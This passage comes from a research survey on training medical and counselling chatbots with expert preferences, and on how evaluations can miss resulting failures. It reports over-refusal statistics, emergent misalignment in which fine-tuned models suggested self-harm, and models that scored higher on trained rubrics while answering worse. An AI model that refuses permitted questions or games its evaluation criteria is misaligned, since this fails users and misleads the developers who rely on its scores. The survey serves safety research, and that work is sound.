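| Harmless requests that look harmful | 17% | nearly 100% | 59% |
| School mathematics problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Everyday user requests | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched requests worked far better, but they let through a few more harmful ones. Refusals stayed above the starting level in nine of ten comparisons across two models and matched it in the tenth, although the paper states that the matched requests brought refusals below that level. For medicine, the result suggests asking pharmacists or nurses for the innocent questions that most resemble dangerous ones, instead of adding thousands of unrelated prompts.

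### Rewarding safe and useful answers

OpenAI's alternative, which Yuan and colleagues call *safe-completions*, stops treating the choice as one between refusing and complying. A model can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores an answer's safety $s$ from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

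$$r = h \times s$$

These invented scores for a request that could serve good or bad ends show the effect:

| Answer | $s$ | $h$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Complete dangerous instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A bare refusal now scores low. Multiplying the scores, rather than averaging them as PsyCoPref does, also prevents other qualities from making up for a complete failure on safety. But it still allows trade-offs near the limit, and here the answer with a minor violation scores highest by a small margin. The result depends heavily on how severely the safety model penalizes small violations, and a specialist's judgement would have the most influence there.

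To test the method, the team trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and the other with safe-completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. Its answers were also more helpful. The largest gain in helpfulness, over one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts, where it replaced bare refusals with explanations and alternatives. Gains on harmless prompts were small, so the experiment is only modest evidence that safe-completions reduce over-refusal.

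The biology results are more relevant. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless look-alikes, the safe-completion model matched the other model on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with safe-completions. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of the improvement.

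Human reviewers compared the matched models' answers to requests related to wrongdoing. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer more helpful 30% of the time. OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on office-type knowledge work and describes their judgements as reflecting general public perceptions of safety. Their ratings are a reasonable check on tone and usefulness, but laypeople are poorly equipped to notice when an answer about biology gives more detail than is safe.

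Safe-completions may also help less in medicine than these results suggest. Opus's replies about alprazolam already resembled safe-completions, giving warnings and alternatives instead of the schedule, and the main evaluation still found a substantial omission. Tang and colleagues count answers that redirect the conversation as refusals if they don't meet the user's expectations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the existing refusal boundary and adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals. This could make a justified refusal kinder, but it would not supply an answer that the model should have given.

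### Testing with harmless look-alikes

Developers can detect over-refusal by testing a model on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The best-known large test, *OR-Bench* (2024), has 80,000 such prompts, along with 600 toxic ones to identify models that comply with everything. In medicine, CARES includes harmless prompts, and *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) describes Health-ORSC-Bench, which covers health questions with both good and bad uses.

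Tests with paired prompts also show that models can be safe without over-refusing. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and their rates of refusing these did not correlate significantly with their rates of carrying out harmful ones. Within some model families, though, the more cautious versions refused more harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them.

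Refusal rates from different tests are hard to compare because the tests use different prompts and definitions. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected prompts close to the point at which models switch from answering to refusing, and found much higher refusal rates than on OR-Bench's general pool. *OpenMTB-Audit* uses "clinical over-refusal" for any failure to mark a cancer treatment recommendation as partly supported, including approving it without the necessary caveats, which is almost the opposite of refusing.

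OR-Bench counts indirect refusals as refusals, so a safe-completion, which declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest, can count against the model, as *DUAL-Bench* (2025) notes. For a medical test, clinicians would need to decide which information an answer to each harmless prompt must contain and which warnings belong in it. To pass, a model would have to tell the granddaughter which tablets she must not crush, rather than only tell her to ask a pharmacist.

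## Changes in behaviour outside the trained domain

Over-refusal mostly affects prompts that resemble the training data. Training on one domain can also change a model's answers to prompts that seem unrelated to it. For example, a model trained on counselling might answer a question about a late parcel differently than it did before the training.

### How training on one domain affects others

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for a counselling message can change other answers. Suppose the model's tendency to open with sympathy is the sum of the weights of whichever of these features a prompt has: signs of distress, a first-person story and a request for advice. A training step that rewards sympathy on a counselling message with all three features raises each weight by 0.1, so the tendency rises by 0.3 on that message. It also rises by 0.2 on "My parcel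 is a week late, what should I do?", which has the last two features, but stays the same on a request to translate a sentence, which has none. Real models have far more features, and nobody chooses them, so it is hard to predict which answers will change together.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model does not directly prevent this, because it is computed only on the training prompts. If every pair comes from counselling, the loss never includes the parcel question.

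The experts' criteria can add to the problem. PsyCoPref's seven principles reward a sympathetic, exploratory style, and every prompt is a message to a therapist. A model trained only on these pairs therefore gets no evidence about when that style is out of place.

Preference training can reduce a model's general abilities, a loss researchers call an *alignment tax*. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of preference pair that cause it. They sorted general pairs by one property at a time, trained a model on each group with DPO, and tested its knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills.

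One property was how strongly the starting model already favoured either answer. Training on the group with the most evenly matched answers lowered the model's general ability by 0.08 points, while training on the fourth group lowered it by 0.84. Kim and colleagues argue that a pair the model already ranks correctly teaches it little but still changes its weights, and that reversing a strong existing preference requires a large change. This is awkward for expert data, because a clinician's label is most useful when it contradicts the model's existing preference. A developer who dropped all such pairs to protect general ability would lose much of what the clinician contributed.

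Another property was the difference in length. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average log-ratios per token of the chosen and rejected answers, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ the mean length. The margin that DPO tries to increase, before multiplying by $\beta$, is

$$\bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, and training makes every token in both answers 1% more likely. The second term is then zero, but the first is about $0.00995 \times 150 = 1.49$. The DPO loss falls even though training has not favoured the wording of one answer over the other. In Kim and colleagues' tests, training on pairs of very unequal length reduced general ability more (by 1.77 points in the third group, against 0.38 in the most equal one). Clinicians tend to choose longer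 answers, so their pairs may carry this risk too. But the differences between these groups are small, and tests of knowledge and coding would not detect a change in tone or in willingness to refuse.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO rewards a growing gap between the two answers, and the gap can grow while both become rarer. Several research teams had noticed this before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it *likelihood displacement* and worked out a cause. These invented figures for the sleeping-tablet question show how it can happen:

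| Answer | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about self-harm and gives a crisis line (chosen) | 50% | 30% |
| Gives only a crisis line (rejected) | 30% | 3% |
| States a dose (not in the pair) | 20% | 67% |

The log-ratio is $\ln(0.30/0.50) = -0.51$ for the chosen answer and $\ln(0.03/0.30) = -2.30$ for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (-0.51 + 2.30) = 0.18$, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. The model has improved by DPO's measure, but it now states a dose two times out of three.

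Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" made "No" and "Never" more likely.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. A DPO step pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder may point towards a third word. Take invented vectors in which the first number stands for disagreement and the second for mildness. The push is then "No" minus "Never", or $(2,1) - (3,0) = (-1,1)$, and each word's score changes by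 the product of its vector with this push:

| Word | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

"No" has gained two points on "Never", as the label required, but "Yes" has gained four points on "No". The example leaves out changes to the vectors themselves, which the full theory includes.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in a more realistic safety test. They had two models each write two answers to unsafe prompts. An automated judge labelled the answers, and a refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and a general reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on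 held-out prompts.

Clinicians' pairs can have the same structure as these pairs, which no clinician labelled. In the MOOVE comparisons, clinicians often gave both answers the same harmlessness score. It is unclear how many of these ties would cause displacement, because two answers can get the same score and still differ a good deal in content. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where the answers that become more likely may be as good as the chosen one.

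Their finding also complicates the advice to build medical pairs by editing an answer as little as possible, because two nearly identical answers might cause displacement. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the amount of text that differed did not predict displacement, but a measure based on the model's internal representation of the two answers did. A developer would therefore have to use the model itself to check minimally edited pairs.

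Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar worked best in the refusal experiment. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike by their measure, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding 85% of the data is much more expensive when physicians, rather than a model, wrote the labels. Adding a supervised loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), another fix, a penalty that applies when the chosen answer becomes less likely, does not overcome DPO's basic limitations.

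In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained with DPO on pairs whose scores differed clearly, then used ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers from closely matched pairs. This beat DPO alone on three general benchmarks. Applied to expert data, the method would use the better of two nearly equal replies as an example to imitate, whereas PsyCoPref's builders discarded such pairs.

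### Preference training tested on a new domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how well preference training on one domain carries over to another. It covered summarisation and everyday question answering rather than safety, and the preferences did not come from professionals. In one test, models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. In the other, they learned from answers on a Reddit forum for engineers and then answered questions from a cooking forum.

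The team compared DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO and ORPO. ORPO trains a model to imitate the chosen answer, penalises the rejected one and needs no reference model. The team also tested several ways to prepare a model for the new domain, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on news summaries before preference training on Reddit. GPT-5-nano judged whether each summary was better than a human-written reference summary. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Llama-3.1-8B won after training only on Reddit summaries.

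| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| DPO, first version | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| DPO, second version | 85.2 | 38.3 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

The two versions of DPO differ in whether SFT came first. Because the scores of methods such as DPO drop so much between Reddit and news, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that these methods do best in the training domain but fail to transfer. However, the better DPO version did almost as well on news as PPO and GRPO, and its scores dropped more mainly because it did much better on Reddit. Every method in the table also improved on the untrained model's news summaries. The improvements therefore carried over only in part, which is a different problem from damage to other abilities. The results also depend on the model, since training OLMo-3-7B with DPO on Reddit data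 barely changed either score.

Scores in the question-answering test usually differed little between engineering and cooking. Some training lowered the scores, and in one run ORPO cut Llama's score on cooking questions from 61.4% to 51.3%. Llama's cooking scores range from 51% to 76% in the paper's table, although the paper describes the question-answering scores as falling within a three-point band.

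In one example, the model's answer changed in a way the scores did not reflect. When a user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey serve a purpose, the untrained model replied that they flavour the gravy. After DPO on the engineering forum, the model explained how vegetables soak up fat, prevent smoke and reduce the risk of fire, and added an anecdote about once having had a fire itself. The judge tended to accept answers in this style as helpful. A model trained on counselling might similarly use therapeutic language when answering practical questions, and a general judge might not mark it down.

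The highest news scores came from *pseudo-labelling*, in which a larger model wrote news summaries and the team marked these as chosen and the human-written ones as rejected. SFT on the larger model's summaries raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.4%, and DPO on the pairs raised it to 78.5%. Training on a tenth of the data worked about as well. But the win rate was how often a judge preferred the model's summary to the human-written one, so the training taught the models to produce the kind of summary that scored well on the test.

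Pseudo-labelling also made the summaries more uniform. The team had each Llama model write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference. Diversity was 0.30 after SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news, 0.23 after DPO, and 0.06 to 0.07 after pseudo-labelling with DPO and similar methods. Diversity was about 0.10 higher with PPO and GRPO than with DPO and ORPO.

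Karouzos and colleagues recommend pseudo-labelling for high-stakes tasks where reliability matters most. That recommendation seems premature for medicine. Giving every patient the same answer is useful if the answer is right, but a mistake would reach everyone who asks. They also warn that a model may copy the style of a new domain without the facts to support it.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

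In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data was harmless. This finding is more relevant to well-meant medical fine-tuning than findings from experiments with deliberately bad data. It does not show how training on preference pairs would affect refusals, since those pairs also include answers the model should avoid.

Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is the closest preference-based counterpart. They used DPO to train models on labels that favoured refusals, yet the models became more willing to comply with unsafe requests. Because the training prompts were themselves unsafe requests, the experiment shows that such labels can weaken refusals within the trained domain. It doesn't test whether preference pairs about diabetes, for example, would weaken refusals about weapons. Preference training can also make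 models refuse too much. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on medical safety prompts, one model began refusing most harmless questions.

More recent controls are fairly reassuring about medical data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 sound medical answers, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to medicine. GPT-4o-mini rated 0.08% of its answers misaligned (harmful or hostile, but coherent) before training and 0.00% afterwards. Training on sound code data instead raised the misaligned share to 1.34% and the incoherent share from about 1% to 11%, so good data can have side effects in some domains. The study used supervised training, with one run per data set, and the questions did not test whether the model would refuse a dangerous request.

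### Wrong advice and emergent misalignment

The side effects are much larger when the training data is bad. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave harmful answers, including suggestions of self-harm, to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Training on wrong medical advice has the same effect. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on subtly harmful medical answers, 19.75% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a rate of 26.8% for a model trained on bad medical advice and tested on 168 prompts from other domains. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment in GPT-4o than obviously wrong ones. This matters for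 labelling because laypeople are most likely to miss subtle errors.

The frequency of the effect varies between studies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, whereas all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) developed it after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The type of data may explain part of the difference. Bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and the misalignment rate for insecure code was only 4.01% in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments.

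Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found more misbehaviour on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The average correlation between distance from the training data and misbehaviour was −0.73. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated a prompt's topic from its task. They trained models on bad answers from one combination at a time, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts, and tested them on all the others. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. If ordinary style spreads in the same way, training on counselling replies would affect financial advice more than summaries of medical notes. Nobody seems to have tested this with sound expert preferences.

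All these models learned from bad answers through supervised training, though Kaczér and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. In sound expert preference data, the harmful answer is normally the rejected one, so training makes it rarer. The findings are therefore weak evidence that good clinical preferences would misalign a model. They are a stronger reason to check the chosen answers for errors, especially where a model or a fixed rule selects them. These models' data sets contained only bad answers, so it is unclear how much harm a few mistakes among thousands of sound pairs would do.

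### Direct tests, and gains outside the domain

A direct test would involve training a chat model on practitioners' own choices, then measuring its refusals, tone and accuracy on unrelated prompts. No such test appears to have been published. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They trained reward models on expert-designed counselling pairs, but tested their chat models only on counselling messages.

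Their results also show that domain pairs need not harm general performance, since adding PsyCoPref to general data slightly raised scores on the general test RewardBench. *LLUMI* (2026) reports a gain in a neighbouring domain. Its model was trained on feedback from online mental health communities, partly through DPO, and its answers to 100 counselling questions from a different benchmark compared well with those of much larger general models. However, GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and the larger models' scores came from an earlier paper that had generated its answers under different conditions. Peer support and counselling are also very similar, so the result is only weak evidence about behaviour in coding or in response to requests for dangerous information.

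### Mixing in general data

The simplest remedy is to include other kinds of prompt in the training data. When Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on equal budgets, the results favoured a mixture of counselling and general preference pairs.

Karouzos and colleagues found a similar result for language models. When SFT covered both Reddit and news before DPO on Reddit preferences, Llama won 68.5% of comparisons on news, compared with 38% or 58% after Reddit data alone. Its score on Reddit stayed at 88%. OLMo scored 67% on news with the mixed data, compared with about 41% with Reddit data alone. With KTO, mixing the data helped less on news and lowered the Reddit score by about twenty points. The added data consisted of example summaries from the same domain that was tested afterwards, whereas a general chatbot has to handle domains that nobody thought to include.

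Developers of medical models already mix medical and general data. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) describes combining medical preference pairs with safety pairs and 141,000 general pairs. Developers also need to know how much general data is enough. Kaczér and colleagues tested adding small amounts while training a model on harmful medical answers. One version added a random 5% of ordinary instruction data. Another added the 5% on which deliberately misaligned models did worst compared with a normal model, leaving out refusals because too many of them made the answers less coherent. The table also includes a version with a KL penalty, which penalises drift from the original model.

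| Safeguard during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 5% random general data | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| 5% selected general data | 1.48% | 52.35% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% |

The last column shows how well the model still learned the behaviour in the medical data, which in this experiment was giving harmful advice. A good safeguard for expert data would keep these values high, because the behaviour would then be worth learning. Selected general data kept them high while preventing nearly all the spillover. The same approach might protect a model during training on expert preferences, but here it was used to stop hostile answers, and stopping the spread of sympathy or caution could require different examples.

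### Stronger penalties and shorter training

The KL penalty in this experiment used only the medical training data, yet it also protected the model's answers to unrelated questions. Shared weights probably explain this too, because keeping the model close to its original behaviour on medical prompts also limits how much its behaviour changes on other prompts.

The penalty can reduce how much the model learns from the new data. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. At the first altered level, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy, while accuracy with the penalty stayed at zero. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. It seems to hinder learning most when the training contradicts a strong habit, such as answering a question before asking for missing details, which clinicians may well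 want to change. The researchers also cite evidence that the protection can disappear after a little further training without the penalty. In DPO, the natural equivalent would be to raise $\beta$, but Karouzos and colleagues kept it at 0.1 throughout, so their comparison can't show whether a higher value would help.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping training before that point removed the misalignment and kept 93% of task performance on average. With medical training, early stopping prevented untruthful answers from spreading in only 67% of cases. Askin and colleagues found that further training on sound answers from almost any topic and task reversed the damage, bringing misalignment close to zero. Both studies used supervised training on bad data, and neither tested whether the same steps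 would undo excessive caution.

### Merging models and routing conversations

A developer can also train a domain model separately and average its weights with those of the general model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{general}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{domain}}$$

This gives the general model when $\alpha = 0$ and the domain model when $\alpha = 1$. A value in between might keep most of the domain skill and general ability. Kim and colleagues list merging among existing remedies for forgetting, but note that such work has mostly concerned supervised training for particular tasks. Whether merging preserves what a model learned from clinicians' preferences is an open question.

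Developers can leave the general model unchanged by using a classifier to detect sensitive conversations and route them to a separate model. OpenAI had begun doing this by October 2025, but it did not publish the effect of routing separately from that of its other changes.

The domain model's behaviour on ordinary prompts would still matter if a classifier decided which messages to route to it. OpenAI estimates that about 100 messages in a million show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the classifier catches 90 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The domain model would then receive 90 messages that show these signs and about 10,000 that don't. More than 99% of the messages it received would be outside the domain it was trained for, so developers would still have to test how it answers ordinary questions, such as one about a late parcel.

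## Why general evaluations miss these changes

Developers usually check a newly trained model by running it on a large set of prompts and comparing its average score with the previous version's. That average can stay the same or improve while the model becomes much worse at one kind of question.

### Small domains in large tests

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, of which 20 (2%) are about medication. Before training, the model fails on 5% of prompts of every kind. After training, it fails on 25% of the medication prompts and still on 5% of the rest. The overall failure rate becomes

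$$0.98 \times 5\% + 0.02 \times 25\% = 5.4\%$$

The rise of 0.4 points is less than the standard error, which is the typical error from having sampled only 1,000 prompts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} = 0.0069, \text{ or about } 0.7 \text{ points}$$

Giving both versions the same prompts removes some of this noise, but the damage would still add only four failures, and a slight improvement elsewhere could hide them. If the failure rate on the other prompts fell from 5% to 4.5%, the overall rate would fall to 4.9% and the developer would report progress.

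A larger general test could detect these changes, but a developer would need about 48,000 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With medication questions alone, about 50 would be enough.

General safety tests cannot replace medical ones. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested general models, medical models and separate safety filters on high-risk medical prompts. The three kinds of system failed in different ways.

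### Averages within a domain

Testing medicine separately helps, but an average over all of medicine can hide the same kind of problem. The MOOVE clinicians' scores varied greatly by specialty. The table below, from *Preferred, Not Safer*, gives the percentage of answers that scored −1 or −2.

| Specialty | Answers | Failed on harmlessness | Failed on accuracy | Failed on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
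| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 1,226 | 24.4% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 31.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The failure rate across all these answers is about 34%. That figure does not show that the models failed on nine out of ten ECGs and on almost no endocrinology questions.

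The table shouldn't be read as a ranking of how dangerous chatbots are in each specialty, because the ECG questions required models to read images, the models tested differed between specialties, and some specialties had harder cases. Across MOOVE, the failure rate for harmlessness also rose from 22% on shorter prompts to 37% on longer ones. General surgery, which the paper calls a "safe haven", had no failures in 41 answers, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

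An average over different kinds of failure can also mislead. For *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), ten mental health professionals wrote 120 questions to provoke six faults. GPT-5 showed the intended fault in 49% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in 51%, but the two models tended to show different faults. On the questions designed to elicit a specific medication, GPT-5 recommended one 97% of the time and Llama 55%. On those designed to elicit unsupported assumptions, GPT-5 made them 17% of the time and Llama 80%. A new version of a model could likewise improve on one fault and worsen on another without much change in its average.

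A very high average leaves few failures to analyse and can hide a high failure rate in one specialty. TechTarget reports that physicians tested 6,924 conversations before OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 failures. If all of them came from one specialty with 280 conversations, the failure rate there would be 10%.

### What automated judges overlook

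Breaking results down by specialty requires many more graded answers, so developers often use LLM judges. The main part of CounselBench tested whether such judges detect what professionals notice. It used 100 real questions from a counselling forum, each with answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. One hundred professionals took part, and five rated each answer without knowing who wrote it. Their ratings agreed well, with an alpha between 0.72 and 0.83, perhaps because they saw four quite different answers side by side.

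Most LLM judges gave higher scores than the professionals did. For a comparison before and after training, this matters less than it seems. Suppose a judge's score follows the experts' score like this:

$$\text{judge's score} = a + b \times \text{experts' score}$$

A generous judge has a high $a$, which cancels out when a developer subtracts one model's score from another's. A judge with $b$ near zero is much worse, because its score hardly changes even when the answers get much worse.

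The LLM judges seem to have had this second problem with toxicity, which in CounselBench includes dismissive and stigmatising language. On a scale where 1 is best, professionals gave Llama's answers an average of 1.36 and the therapists' answers 2.56. The LLM judges gave the lowest toxicity ratings to answers from every source. Most of the judges also found none of the sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or factually wrong.

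The evidence that judges rank models wrongly is weaker. In the paper's main example, the judges placed Gemini above GPT-4 on overall quality and the professionals placed it below, but the professionals' averages were nearly tied, at 3.26 and 3.28.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi et al., 2026) compared four LLM judges with three experts on 1,000 conversations. It measured how consistently the judges and experts ranked nine models, using a version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that ignores differences in strictness. The ICC was 0.85 to 0.95 for how much guidance the answers gave, but only 0.26 to 0.69 for safety, with very wide margins of error. Safety scored lower partly because the experts' average safety scores for the nine models differed by only half a point, which made the models hard to rank. A developer comparing two versions of one model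 will often face equally small differences.

More specific questions can help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) presents seven yes-or-no questions, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, about replies to users with psychosis. One asks whether the reply validates a delusion, and another whether it fails to suggest professional help. Four models replied to 16 messages adapted from clinical case descriptions. Two people judged all 64 replies and settled their disagreements, then three LLM judges answered the same questions.

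Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.80. A majority vote of the three judges scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Agreement was highest on the most concrete question. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but the majority vote scored only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished a delusion. Such embellishment can be serious. When one user described hostile forces trying to take their magical powers, Llama suggested creating a protective barrier.

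The two human raters had no clinical training, so this study shows that judges can apply clinicians' questions roughly as well as briefed laypeople do. The VERA-MH study is better evidence of how judges compare with clinicians. Its judges matched the clinicians' consensus well but missed about a fifth of the most serious failures. Reese and colleagues also included no users without psychosis. A reply that only told the user to see a doctor would pass all seven of their questions, so a model could score well while offering very little, as it could on the CARES safety score.

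Judges can still make mistakes when the criteria are concrete. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which judges give an answer a high score on a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information.

### Training and testing on the same criteria

A test based on the same expert criteria as the training data can measure how well the model learned those criteria, but it will miss changes in anything the experts left out. For example, if the principles for a good counselling reply omit psychiatric referral, a model can stop suggesting it without losing points.

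*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this problem in small medical models trained on rubrics. The same judge scored the same answers on two sets of criteria. The trained models beat the untrained one on criteria about how much an answer covers, but did worse than it on physicians' criteria that the team had kept out of training. Since only the criteria differed, they must explain the difference in results.

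The team also had two other judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all. These results are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than the single-run results from Mahmoud and colleagues, but all the judges were language models.

Training also made the judge less reliable on the model's answers. Before training, a judge from the same model family as the training judge disagreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, passing answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training, it did so on nearly half. A developer who validates a judge only on the old model's answers may therefore overestimate its accuracy on the new model's answers.

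The obvious remedy is to have different experts write the training and test criteria. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases of clinical documentation, an average of two per case. A developer who collected rubrics for chatbot answers in a similar way could train on one clinician's rubric and test on another's. In that study, rubrics written by language models agreed with clinicians' rubrics nearly as closely as clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, partly because better notes all scored near the maximum. But model-written rubrics are risky for a held-out test because they may omit the same things as the training criteria.

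### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench is a large improvement on multiple-choice exams. According to *Medmarks* (2026), HealthBench's physician-written criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. Its conversations fall into seven themes, so developers can report more than a single overall score.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. The score for one conversation is

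$$\frac{\text{points for all criteria the answer meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

and the overall score is the plain average over conversations. This allows good points to make up for dangerous ones. Take the earlier rubric for the warfarin question, which gives 5 points for advising against ibuprofen, 2 for a safer painkiller, 3 for the signs of bleeding and −5 for a dangerous dose. An answer that meets all four criteria, including the last, scores

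$$\frac{5+2+3-5}{10} = 0.5$$

An answer that only advises against ibuprofen is incomplete, but it scores 0.5, the same as an answer that could poison the user. The average counts both equally. It also gives an emergency the same weight as a request to tidy up clinical notes.

The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third lower than average performance, and that models still do not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another and does not formally link its criteria to medical evidence.

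Some newer benchmarks limit how far one strength can offset another weakness. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to answers that fall below a threshold set with physicians. PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed* (2026), tests models on tasks in electronic health records and counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. It has 670 checkpoints across 100 cases, so a model that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently, would complete only about 71% of cases.

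OpenAI's successor benchmark, HealthBench Professional, uses questions from clinicians and adjusts scores for answer length. Its criteria seem mostly sound. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model, with some manual checking, to compare 985 clinical criteria with medical guidelines. It found that the guidelines supported 89% of the criteria and contradicted 28 of them. This check covers only existing criteria, so it can't show which ones are missing.

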